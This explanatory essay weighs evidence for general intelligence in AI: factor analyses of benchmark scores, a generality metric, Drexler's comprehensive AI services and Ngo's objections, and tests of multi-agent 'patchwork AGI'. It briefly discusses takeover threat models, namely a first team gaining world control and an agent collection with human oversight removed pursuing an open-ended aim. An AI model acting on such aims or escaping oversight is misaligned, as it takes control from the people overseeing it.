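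Hardy and colleagues compared six possible factor structures, which is more informative than reporting one percentage. They did this partly by checking how well each structure predicted answers they had held back. A single general factor predicted them fairly well. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rate the right one as more likely to be correct 90% of the time. A general factor together with a separate factor for each benchmark reached 95%. Six unrelated factors also reached 95%, but they couldn't explain why models that do well on one benchmark do well on the others. The combination of general and specific factors fits best overall, although the answers contained some patterns that none of the six structures could explain.

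Epoch AI also found a hint of a second dimension. Models that rank high on it are good at tasks that involve many steps on a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models were all from Anthropic and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. The dimension is only borderline statistically significant, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agents that write code.

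Krakauer argues that the general factor is already breaking up as companies turn to models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm anything. When he instead added models cumulatively to a single sample, the first component always accounted for at least 90% of the variance.

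He also found that after removing the general component from the five-test results, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. The five tests count almost equally towards the component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its general level on one test has to be below it on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting. MATH and GPQA Diamond, two tests of difficult reasoning, were still positively correlated (0.59), as were a test of school arithmetic and a test of short coding problems (0.53).

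### Why models' scores rise together

The most obvious reason that scores on different benchmarks correlate is that companies improve their models at everything from one year to the next. A sample that mixes models from 2023 and 2025 will therefore show strong correlations between any two benchmarks, just as height and vocabulary correlate in a school with pupils aged five to sixteen. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the benchmarks belonged to different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that release date and computing power both affect these figures. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

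Krakauer tried to correct for this by asking whether each model was better or worse than expected for its release date. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so release date explains some of the first component's share but not most of it.

Model size is another common cause. In Hardy and colleagues' data, differences in the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores. In the 2023 study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Larger models have usually also had more data and computing power, and all of these could raise many separate abilities at once.

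Models also resemble one another because companies train them on overlapping collections of internet text and then tune them with the same well-known benchmarks in mind. Many of the 4,000 models in Hardy and colleagues' study are modified copies of a few originals, so the study has far fewer than 4,000 independent cases. A psychologist would have the same problem with a sample of 4,000 people who came from a dozen families and had all attended the same school.

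Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them. Suppose one company can afford good training data for law, medicine and coding, and a poorer company can afford only a little of each. The richer company's model will be better at all three, so budget will be the common factor that makes the scores correlate, even if training on law never helps with coding.

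What we can infer from high scores on familiar benchmarks depends on which world we live in. If there is a single underlying ability, a model that does well on 39 benchmarks will probably do well at a fortieth task that nobody prepared it for. If the abilities are separate, we know only about the 39. Epoch AI takes the "Claude" dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It also notes that developers are spending heavily on specialised training data, which would be strange if one improvement carried over to everything. The truth may well be a mixture. Epoch AI suggests trying an unusual benchmark and checking whether the usual ranking holds, but outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for it.

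Researchers could test for transfer directly by training copies of one model on different subjects and checking whether each copy improves at subjects it wasn't trained on. This would be better than collecting more correlations between the scores of finished models, which are only indirect evidence of transfer.

### A general factor does not make a model general

Even a perfect general factor would not show what any one model can do, because it describes only differences between models. If three models score 10, 20 and 30 out of 100 on law, and each gets the same score on medicine, one factor explains all the variance in their scores, but all three are bad at both subjects.

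The method also misses abilities that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample did the same, scores on that test would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything and the test would drop out of the analysis. A similar problem arises when every leading model gets nearly full marks. Krakauer mentions that older benchmarks stop being informative once models reach the ceiling. The factor can therefore come only from tests on which models still differ, and those may not be the tests that matter for AGI.

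The choice of tests is a problem even where models do differ. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to this, and notes that psychologists spent decades assembling a set of tests that covers most of human intelligence. Nobody has done the same for AI, which may need different tests. A set made up mostly of mathematics, coding and science questions will tend to produce a factor that reflects ability in those subjects.

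Haznitrama and colleagues found a single general factor behind models' scores on ten standard benchmarks, but some of the same kinds of model did badly on puzzles that people find easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box-searching test, and its results varied widely over three identical runs. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one picture version and 0.99 once the researchers added a written description with no new information. These models date from 2025, so the scores may not apply to current ones, but they still show that a general factor doesn't rule out failures on easy tasks.

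The same limit applies to any index that reduces a model to one number. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a score of 162.48. The difference is good evidence that Fable 5 is better overall at what the benchmarks test, but it doesn't show whether Fable 5 has filled any of the gaps in GPT-5's profile.

### Measuring generality apart from capability

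*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), by José Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues, proposes a measure that needs results from only one system rather than a population of models. It also needs a difficulty rating for each task. The evaluator plots the share of tasks the system solves at each level of difficulty. The area under this curve is the system's capability. The system's generality depends on the shape of the curve, and is highest when the system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

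Imagine ten levels of difficulty with the same number of tasks at each.

| System | What it solves | Capability | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything at levels 1 to 5, nothing above | 5 | High |
| B | Half the tasks at every level | 5 | Low |
| C | Everything at levels 1 and 2, nothing above | 2 | High |

Systems A and B solve the same number of tasks, so an ordinary average would rate them equal. But B could be a specialist that solves every mathematical problem, however hard, and fails every other kind, however easy. System C is much less capable than either but still general, like a young child who can do a little of everything. A single total cannot show how general a system is, and neither can the general factor, which is a property of the whole group of systems, not of any one system.

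The measure also makes sense of limited generality. A system counts as general if it has no large gaps below its own limit, whereas LeCun's objection would require it to solve everything.

The weak point of this measure is that it depends on how difficulty is rated. People find it easy to remember yesterday's shopping list and hard to do calculus, and GPT-5 had the opposite profile. If we rate tasks by how hard people find them, GPT-5 fails many easy tasks and solves many hard ones, so its generality is low. If we rate them by how hard language models find them, the memory tasks move to the top of the scale, the curve becomes much steeper, and GPT-5 looks far more general with the same answers. Human ratings are the natural choice for a claim about human-level AI, and anyone making that claim should say they used them.

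## When a collection of specialists counts as one intelligence

One AI system can often fill a gap in another. If a language model doesn't retain yesterday's conversation, its owner can attach a program that only stores and retrieves past conversations. By adding specialists, the owner might end up with a collection that can do everything a person can. That would make the some-system reading true, but it is less clear whether the collection would be one general intelligence or many narrow ones. Some researchers see little difference, because they think the human mind is also a collection of specialists.

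### A mind with no general part

Marvin Minsky gave the classic version of this view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He thought the mind consists of many simple processes, none of them intelligent. He called them agents, but they are far simpler than today's AI agents. In his best-known example, a child builds a tower of blocks. A process called Builder switches on three others: Begin picks a place for the tower, Add puts another block on top, and End determines when the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find, Get and Put, and so on down to muscle movements. Builder seems to know how to build towers when considered together with all the processes it sets in motion, but on its own it only switches other processes on and off. Minsky concluded that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

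Minsky also complained about AI's "dumb specialists", but the two views are compatible because he thought the arrangement of the parts mattered as much as the parts themselves. When someone pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one, young children usually say there is now more water. Minsky supposed that such a child already has one process that compares heights, another that compares widths, and a third that remembers that nobody added any water. In his account, the child at first goes by height. Later the child develops a manager for the height and width processes, and when those two disagree, the manager uses the memory instead. The child now gives the right answer without having learned any new way to compare jars. Minsky called this idea Papert's principle, after his colleague Seymour Papert. It holds that some of the most important steps in mental growth are new ways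 of managing skills one already has.

Minsky's theory therefore implies only that a mind can be general without having any general part. That is much easier to believe than the stronger claim that any large enough collection of specialists is intelligent.

### Many tools or one powerful faculty

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed, on a blog in 2008 and in a live debate in 2011, mainly over whether the first team to build an advanced AI could quickly gain control of much of the world. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, wrote that the answer depends on whether powerful insights remain undiscovered about how to think in general, rather than about how to think about particular topics. A team that found such an insight could pull far ahead, but if general ability comes from a vast number of modest tools and facts, nobody can acquire it all at once.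 AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that the key to intelligence is many tools, none of them fully general.

According to Hanson, Yudkowsky gave six reasons to expect powerful general insights, including the general factor in human test scores and humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees, their close relatives. Hanson answered that the scores could correlate because abilities help one another or because brains differ in some overall chemical resource. He thought humans' advantage over chimpanzees came from culture, because language let people pass on knowledge precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for that knowledge.

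The reply about culture is only half convincing. It explains how a population can know far more than any of its members, but a person must still be able to learn whatever skills the neighbours have, whether making arrows or keeping accounts. A brain that can do that already has a fairly general capacity to learn, even if almost everything it knows came from other people.

Hanson also argued from the history of AI. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined many small contributions, and most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power. He expected future AIs to owe their breadth mainly to vast knowledge and computing power, with only minor help from new general designs. Large language models partly support his view, since they need enormous amounts of both. But they don't look much like a collection of separately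 built tools, because their developers use much the same training method on text about law, chemistry and cookery, and get one model that can discuss all three.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) contains the most detailed plan for getting general ability from specialists. It proposes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which many systems each use limited resources to do a limited job for a client. Some translate, some design aircraft, and some coordinate the others. Drexler objected to the common assumption that very advanced AI must be a single agent with its own goals.

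No fixed list of services could cover every task, because people keep thinking of new tasks. Drexler's solution is to include services that build other services. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a collection that can build whatever service it lacks has that ability, even if no single system in it does. He says a well-integrated collection of this kind would itself be general artificial intelligence.

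Drexler also explains how the collection might match a request to the right service. Software can represent each task as a point in a many-dimensional space, with similar tasks close together, so that each service covers a region. Suppose a hospital wants a program to read an unusual type of scan. The collection looks for the nearest services, which needn't take long, since an algorithm he cites could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million points in milliseconds. If the task falls in a gap between regions, a training service builds a new program for it, perhaps by adapting one that reads similar scans. This takes data and computing time, so the first hospital to ask has to wait. If no existing training method works, the collection falls back on services that do AI research, which are broader still but slower and more expensive.

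Drexler separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and an expert who could no longer form new memories would still be an intelligent expert. In people the two usually go together, but software developers can put them in different programs, so a program that reads scans doesn't have to be able to train programs.

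### Ngo's objections, and what language models changed

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed these ideas with Drexler, doubted that a collection of services would work as well as a unified system. He argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to say which service would hold that impression, or how it would pass the impression to a separate essay-writing service.

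Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services all needed to understand language and plan ahead, unifying them would be more efficient than building those abilities a hundred times, especially if the unified system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. He added that developers can't avoid the problem by letting the modules' roles develop on their own, because each service in Drexler's plan has a definite, known task. Without that condition, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the plan would no longer exclude anything.

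Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, compared the question with one that economists ask about companies. A car maker can make its own tyres or buy them. Firms tend to keep work inside when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Hanson observed that people have often overestimated how far companies would merge, and suspected that Drexler's critics were making the same mistake about AI. The comparison is useful because it makes the size of the natural units an empirical question. It doesn't settle the matter, because a developer can train one model on the data for two jobs, whereas a company can't merge two employees into one person who knows both.

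OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and language models soon did many jobs for which he had expected separate systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the report's main omission was foundation models, which developers train broadly once and then adapt to many uses. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler conceded that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services. He also conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build.

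Drexler still thought the services model fitted well, with some justification. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training or instructions, and connect them to search engines and other models. General models have made specialists easier to produce. So Ngo was right that shared faculties would end up in one model, and Drexler was right that people would use such models as components of larger systems. Neither point settles whether the larger system is one intelligence. But products that all run on the same general model are a poor example of generality arising from narrow parts, because at least one of the parts is already general.

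### Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell against Kilov

A more recent dispute is about what such a collection would lack. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability from intelligence. A pocket calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but they don't consider it intelligent, because it can't draw analogies between its methods or modify a rule to do something new. A gifted mathematician is nearly the reverse, good at analogies but rather poor at calculating. The paper describes intelligence as doing "more with less". Its example is the inverse square law, by which a force or signal falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists who understand it for gravity can apply the same idea to electric charge, light and sound. Someone who learned a separate rule for each would get the same answers by doing "more with more".

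They think language models have shown only capability so far, and newer achievements would not necessarily change their minds. A critic could easily call the huge team effort behind the Navier–Stokes proof "more with more", although human mathematicians also do a lot of work before they reach a short idea.

Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replied in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that this standard would also exclude most human thought. He argues that human experts rely on large stores of specialised routines and seldom on elegant principles. If we call the experts intelligent, he says, then to be consistent we must say the same of an "archipelago of experts", meaning millions of artificial specialists with no shared principles or representations.

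His evidence begins with a well-known experiment on analogy. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. The students had already memorised a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once, because a large force on any one road would set off mines. In one version of the experiment, they also memorised two irrelevant stories.

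| What the students had read | Hint that a story might help? | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| The general and two irrelevant stories | No | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| The general and two irrelevant stories | Yes | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| The general only | Not yet | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| The general only | Yes, after a first attempt | 28 of 37 (76%) |
| One irrelevant story | No | 1 of 10 (10%) |

The figure of 3 in 15 may be too high. Two of the three gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection unprompted. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and found that people who received no hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

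Kilov is right that people are bad at noticing analogies. But his argument also requires that people have no general way of using one field's ideas in another, and the second row of the table counts against this. The hint didn't say which of the three stories was relevant or how, yet with it nearly everyone matched the soldiers to rays and the fortress to a tumour. Kilov compares the 20% with results from two easier versions of the experiment, in which students could look back at the story, but leaves out the 11 of 12, which is the fairest comparison. The students had lacked a prompt to search their memory, and once they had one, they could do what Krakauer and colleagues say calculators can't.

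The rest of his evidence concerns experts:

- Surgeons' years of experience didn't predict their scores on a simulator for keyhole surgery. Only earlier practice on that simulator did.
- Radiologists were no better than other people at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures.
- Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are in random places.
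- Expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.
- Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 in ordinary chess but only drew 3–3 a month later, when both players had computers to help with tactics.

These findings are good evidence that high-level skill is narrow, but weaker evidence that a person is a collection of separate specialists. A radiologist who does no better than average at *Where's Waldo?* can still play it, whereas a program that only reads X-rays can't. Human experts have a broad base of ordinary competence that isolated specialist programs lack. The findings also measure what experts have learned, not what they could learn. A neurologist may be poor at diagnosing heart disease, as Kilov reports, but she could have trained as a cardiologist instead.

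Kilov also suggests that scientists who repeatedly find unifying principles may be the lucky few among thousands who try, just as some people will toss a long run of heads. He says that if 10,000 people each tossed a coin 20 times, ten would get at least 15 heads. The correct figure is about 207, which strengthens his point. Luck may explain which scientists succeed, but it doesn't explain how any of them had an idea that joined two fields. Kilov accepts that such transfer is sometimes genuine and gives the inverse square law as an example.

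His objection succeeds against a strict reading of Krakauer and colleagues. If every intelligent act had to use a compact principle, most of what doctors and lawyers do would not qualify. A more reasonable requirement is that an intelligence *can* adapt what it knows when its routines don't apply, even if it seldom has to. People can do this, with effort and not very reliably. Whether a collection of specialists can do it depends on what connects them.

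### New combinations of old skills

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the connections. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 specialists, each with one skill, and that a task can call for any five of the skills together. The number of different sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,250,291,250,200

or about 8.25 trillion. A developer who prepared a specialist for one combination every second would need about 261,000 years to finish. Adding a single new skill would then create another 41 billion combinations. Parts that someone prepares one at a time can't cover such a space, so the collection needs a way to combine skills it already has.

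Most of those combinations are probably useless. Hardly anyone needs help that draws on beekeeping, Latin verse, tax law, welding and chess. But if only one combination in a million were useful, that would still leave 8.25 million tasks. People can't do them all either, but they can often make a tolerable attempt at a combination that is new to them, such as explaining a relative's medical bill in another language without causing alarm.

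A dispatcher that only sends each task to the right specialist doesn't solve this problem, because it can still handle only 1,000 kinds of task. To combine skills, something has to split up the task, pass results from one specialist to another and notice when the results don't fit together. Sometimes the skills have to be used at the same time. In the example of the medical bill, choosing the gentlest accurate word requires knowing both the language and the family, so neither a translator nor a counsellor with only half of that knowledge can do it. This is Ngo's point about his essay in another form. The more closely the skills interact, the more the system combining them has to understand about each one, and the more it resembles a general intelligence.

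Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, takes a position between those of Kilov and his opponents. He agrees that intelligence needs a large store of learned patterns, and thinks language models supply one. In his view, they lack a layer of control that selects the relevant patterns, checks the reasoning, remembers earlier commitments and decides when to stop. One of his experiments suggests that a model can do some of the selecting itself. When he gave models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7), every leading model he tested answered 11 to 8 − 3, without anyone having to build a specialist for the new rule. The rule change is tiny, however, and a long project would test the other three functions much harder.

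An evaluator could test how well a system combines its skills by measuring each skill separately, then testing combinations of them. The combinations would be picked at random after the developer has finished work on the system, so that nobody can prepare for them. If each skill works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, a task that needs five of them should succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A system that scores close to 77% loses almost nothing by combining its skills, while one that scores 20% can't combine them reliably, even if both have the same high average on the separate skills.

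The services in Drexler's plan don't all have to exist in advance, so the plan could pass this test if the services that build and coordinate others can handle unfamiliar requests. Kilov's archipelago would fail if its islands were as isolated as he says, but in his introduction he allows "tenuous bridges" between them, and any generality in the system would depend on those bridges.

### A switchboard and a single mind with the same answers

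Suppose a switchboard that routes tasks to specialists passes every test, including tests of new combinations, and a single model passes them all with the same answers. A measure based only on behaviour, such as Legg and Hutter's, must give the same score to any two systems that always act alike.

A measure of learning efficiency such as Chollet's can distinguish a single model from a switchboard of specialists. Suppose both score 90% on law, medicine and accounting, and their owner then wants them to assess insurance claims, which draws on all three. The single model learns the job from 50 examples because it can reuse what it knows, while the switchboard needs a new specialist, which takes 5,000 examples to train. Their equal scores on the old tests didn't show this difference. The switchboard could instead be the more efficient learner if it came with an excellent training service and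 the single model learned slowly. The evaluator would then have to decide whether the training service is part of the system, because without it the switchboard can't learn at all.

The two systems might even behave identically during the lessons, each needing 50 examples. Chollet's formula would still give the switchboard a lower score if its developers had built in more of the solution beforehand. An evaluator couldn't detect this difference by watching the two systems and would have to know how they were made.

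Maudlin's objection to judging intelligence by behaviour uses a version of a look-up table that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies was the programmers'.

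Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. If a conversation could continue sensibly in just ten ways after each word, there would be 10⁸⁰ conversations of 80 words, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an hour of conversation runs to thousands of words. Block knew this and replied that his argument was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be possible in principle. But a real system of feasible size that converses well on any subject can't be doing it by looking up whole conversations, so it must be working out at least some of its answers.

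The argument is therefore a weaker objection to a collection of specialists than it first appears, because each specialist can work out new answers within its field. A chess engine computes most of its moves rather than looking them up, and a translation model can translate sentences that nobody has written before. If any part of a switchboard resembles Block's machine, it is the dispatcher, which might be only a long list of which specialist handles which request. When such a list fails on a request its writers didn't foresee, the failure shows that the system's apparent breadth came from them.

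### One intelligence or one agent

A collection of specialists might be able to do everything and still not act as a single agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group of people, such as a court or a company, is an agent in its own right. They define an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and aims for how things should be, and that acts on its beliefs to achieve its aims. The difficult part for a group is keeping its beliefs consistent, which the usual methods of pooling opinions don't guarantee.

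Their central problem can also arise with three medical AI models in place of people. The models vote on whether a patient has an infection, whether a certain drug would help if she has one, and whether to conclude that the drug will help her.

| | She has the infection | If she has it, the drug will help | The drug will help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
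| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but the majority view contradicts itself. List and Pettit proved that no voting method can always avoid this if it treats all members alike, treats all questions alike and accepts any consistent set of opinions. A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these conditions. For instance, it could vote only on the first two questions and deduce the third answer from the results. The group would then conclude that the drug will help, although two of its three members think it won't. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to regard the group as having a view of its own.

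When a system sends each question to a specialist program, the specialists can contradict one another. If one program diagnoses an infection, another rates the drug and a third writes the treatment plan, each answer may be defensible even though the three are inconsistent. To act as one agent, the collection needs a mechanism that detects the conflict and changes or drops one of the answers. An evaluator can test for this by asking related questions that go to different specialists, and by checking whether the system's earlier answers constrain its later ones.

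Agency and generality are separate questions, however. List and Pettit's example of a simple agent is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, a very narrow task. Drexler's collection would be general without being an agent. He points out that its members may compete with and criticise one another, and he considers this an advantage because a system without goals of its own is less likely to pursue bad ones. Such a collection could count as an AGI under a definition based on doing tasks, but not under OpenAI's charter if "highly autonomous" means that the system works as one agent.

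Ngo doubted that a collection would stay in that condition. Companies would have reasons to remove people from the process whenever they slowed it down. Combining the services for new tasks would also require an overseer that knew a lot about the world and could follow plans over long periods. If its owners gave it an open-ended aim such as maximising shareholder value, the collection would have beliefs, an aim and the means to act on them. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

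## Testing whether a team of agents can do more than its members

Drexler imagined that people would design a collection of AI services. A similar collection may form without being designed, because companies keep connecting agents to tools, to data and to one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the possible result a patchwork AGI, meaning a network of agents that has general ability although none of its members has it alone. The hypothesis is that a network will be able to do everything people routinely do before any single system can. This is a stronger claim than that a group of AIs can do some things better than one of them, which hardly anyone doubts.

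### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the fact that current models are better at some tasks than others. Agents have different weaknesses, so an agent that receives a task could pass it to whichever agent is best at it or has the right tools. If none is good enough, they could divide the task, restate it or work on it together.

The paper's example is a financial report. Agent A takes the request and plans the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. Together they can do financial analysis, which none of the four can do alone.

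This example is weaker than it looks, because the agents may differ only in their tools. Suppose B, C and D are the same language model, but B has a search engine, C has a document reader and D has a code interpreter. Agent A could then write the report alone if it had all three tools. Tomašev and colleagues also note that developers often tune an agent's harness to one field, which makes it perform somewhat worse in others, but a model can switch harnesses too. Supporting the hypothesis would require cases where no single agent could do the work even with all the others' tools and harnesses.

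The economic argument is that the best models cost too much for most jobs. A company that sorts a million invoices doesn't need a model that can prove theorems, and a small model trained on invoices would be cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues expect this kind of demand to produce countless specialist models, along with software that sends each task to the right one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work.

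That is a good reason to expect large networks of agents, but not to expect them to be more general than the best single model. If one model could do every job in the network at ten times the price, the network would save money without adding any ability. The hypothesis is also a claim about timing. The 2025 paper noted that most models failed at software tasks that took people longer than three hours, and models have since passed that limit by a wide margin. Each such advance leaves fewer tasks that a network could do before a single model can.

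Agents also need a way to communicate. Connecting 1,000 agents would take 499,500 custom links if every pair needed its own, but only one connection per agent if they shared a standard. Two such standards are the Model Context Protocol, which links models to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents send requests to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards could matter as much as the agents' own skills, and that a patchwork AGI will come later if connecting agents remains expensive. However, a standard sets only the format of a message. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the descriptions attached to outside tools vary wildly in quality, and that a bad one can lead an agent to take a completely wrong approach.

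The network might include people, which Tomašev and colleagues admit could make the idea trivial, since AI with enough human help can already do almost anything. They would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow expert jobs or physical ones. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would not qualify, because staff chose the problem and moved agents between groups. Even the weaker version is hard to test fairly. If a network hires a lawyer for the one difficult question in a legal task, its score on that task partly reflects the lawyer's ability.

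### Signs that it had arrived

Nobody releases a patchwork AGI, so there is no obvious point at which to run a standard set of tests on it, as a company can with a new model. Tomašev and colleagues think it could emerge gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for distributing tasks, and that it might not need a central coordinator. Their main criterion is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups can do and how often new groupings produce new abilities. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores".

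The clusters are the weakest of these signs, since two agents can exchange many useless messages. The main criterion is sound but takes a lot of work to apply. A market of only 100 agents contains about 75 million possible teams of five, so an observer could test only a tiny sample. The observer would also have to keep retesting each member alone, because an update could enable one model to do a task that had previously needed the network.

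*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), a September essay for the DeepMind Institute, also suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more than any one model. It compares this with major transitions in the history of life, such as the change from single cells to multicellular bodies, and describes those transitions as highly social. An earlier paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), called the popular picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong".

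Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes two of the essay's more specific claims. The first is that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. The second is that a network's intelligence will lie in its rules, procedures and feedback, and that a good harness can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. The second claim is plausible, since changing the harness has produced some very large gains on ARC-AGI-3. But a better harness can also help a single agent, so these gains don't show that a society of agents is necessary.

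The comparison with evolution is suggestive at best, because developers can combine many abilities in one model, whereas cells couldn't combine theirs in one cell. The new essay is also in some tension with the 2023 essay in which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had already achieved generality. If they were right, a society of such models has general members from the start, so "AGI" in the new essay must mean something more, presumably a higher level of ability.

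### What a fair test needs

A team of five agents may beat one agent because its members have different skills, because they divided the work well, or because they did five times as much computing. An experiment with four conditions could separate these explanations. The scores here are invented.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One general agent | 40% |
| The same agent with five times the computing budget | 55% |
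| Five copies of that agent, sharing the larger budget | 58% |
| Five different specialists, sharing the larger budget | 71% |

Of the 31-point difference between the first and last rows, 15 points come from the larger budget, 3 from dividing the work among copies, and 13 from the specialists' different abilities. Comparing only those two rows would therefore overstate the effect of teamwork. Only the 13 points from different abilities support the claim that narrow parts add up to something broader.

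The budget matters because repeated attempts can raise a score even if the agents never communicate. Suppose five copies of an agent answer a question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. With only two possible answers, a majority vote will be right 68% of the time. If answers are easy to check, the team needs only one copy to be right, which happens 99% of the time. The single agent it is compared with should therefore get the same number of attempts. That agent should also have every tool the team has, and it should be the best one available, because beating an average member is too easy.

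The tasks have to come from several fields, because a team that excels at searching the web may only be an excellent search product. The tasks should also require unfamiliar combinations of skills.

Finally, evaluators have to check whether the members are specialists. They can test each member on the other members' jobs, or shuffle the roles and run the whole test again. If the agents called "accountant" and "translator" do each other's jobs just as well as their own, they aren't specialists in those jobs. Such a team may still be very useful, but its success doesn't show that narrow parts can add up to generality.

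Even a careful comparison between two teams can leave out an obvious baseline. In a small experiment, *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) compared the forecasts of five agents that had different roles and information with those of five identical agents. The diverse team won on 9 of the 14 nights. Its overall Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.0225, against 0.0275 for the clones (lower is better). But giving the same probability every time did as well as either team. Scores this low are easy to get when the events are rare. For example, someone who always forecasts 2% for events that happen 2% of the time scores 0.0196 without knowing anything else about them.

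### What the controlled comparisons found

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers from Google and MIT tested single agents against four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the software combined their results. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams exchanged messages as equals, and hybrid teams combined these two arrangements. The six sets of tasks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and computer terminals. All 260 configurations had matching instructions, tools and computing budgets.

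The results depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better at web browsing. At planning, where each step limits what can come next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. These are relative changes, so an 80.8% gain would raise a score of 30% to about 54%, and a 70% loss would reduce it to 9%.

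Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to communication between agents. A single agent can see everything it has done so far, but members of a team have to condense what they know into messages, which loses some information and uses up part of a fixed budget. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold in independent teams, where nobody checked the work before the software combined it, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator.

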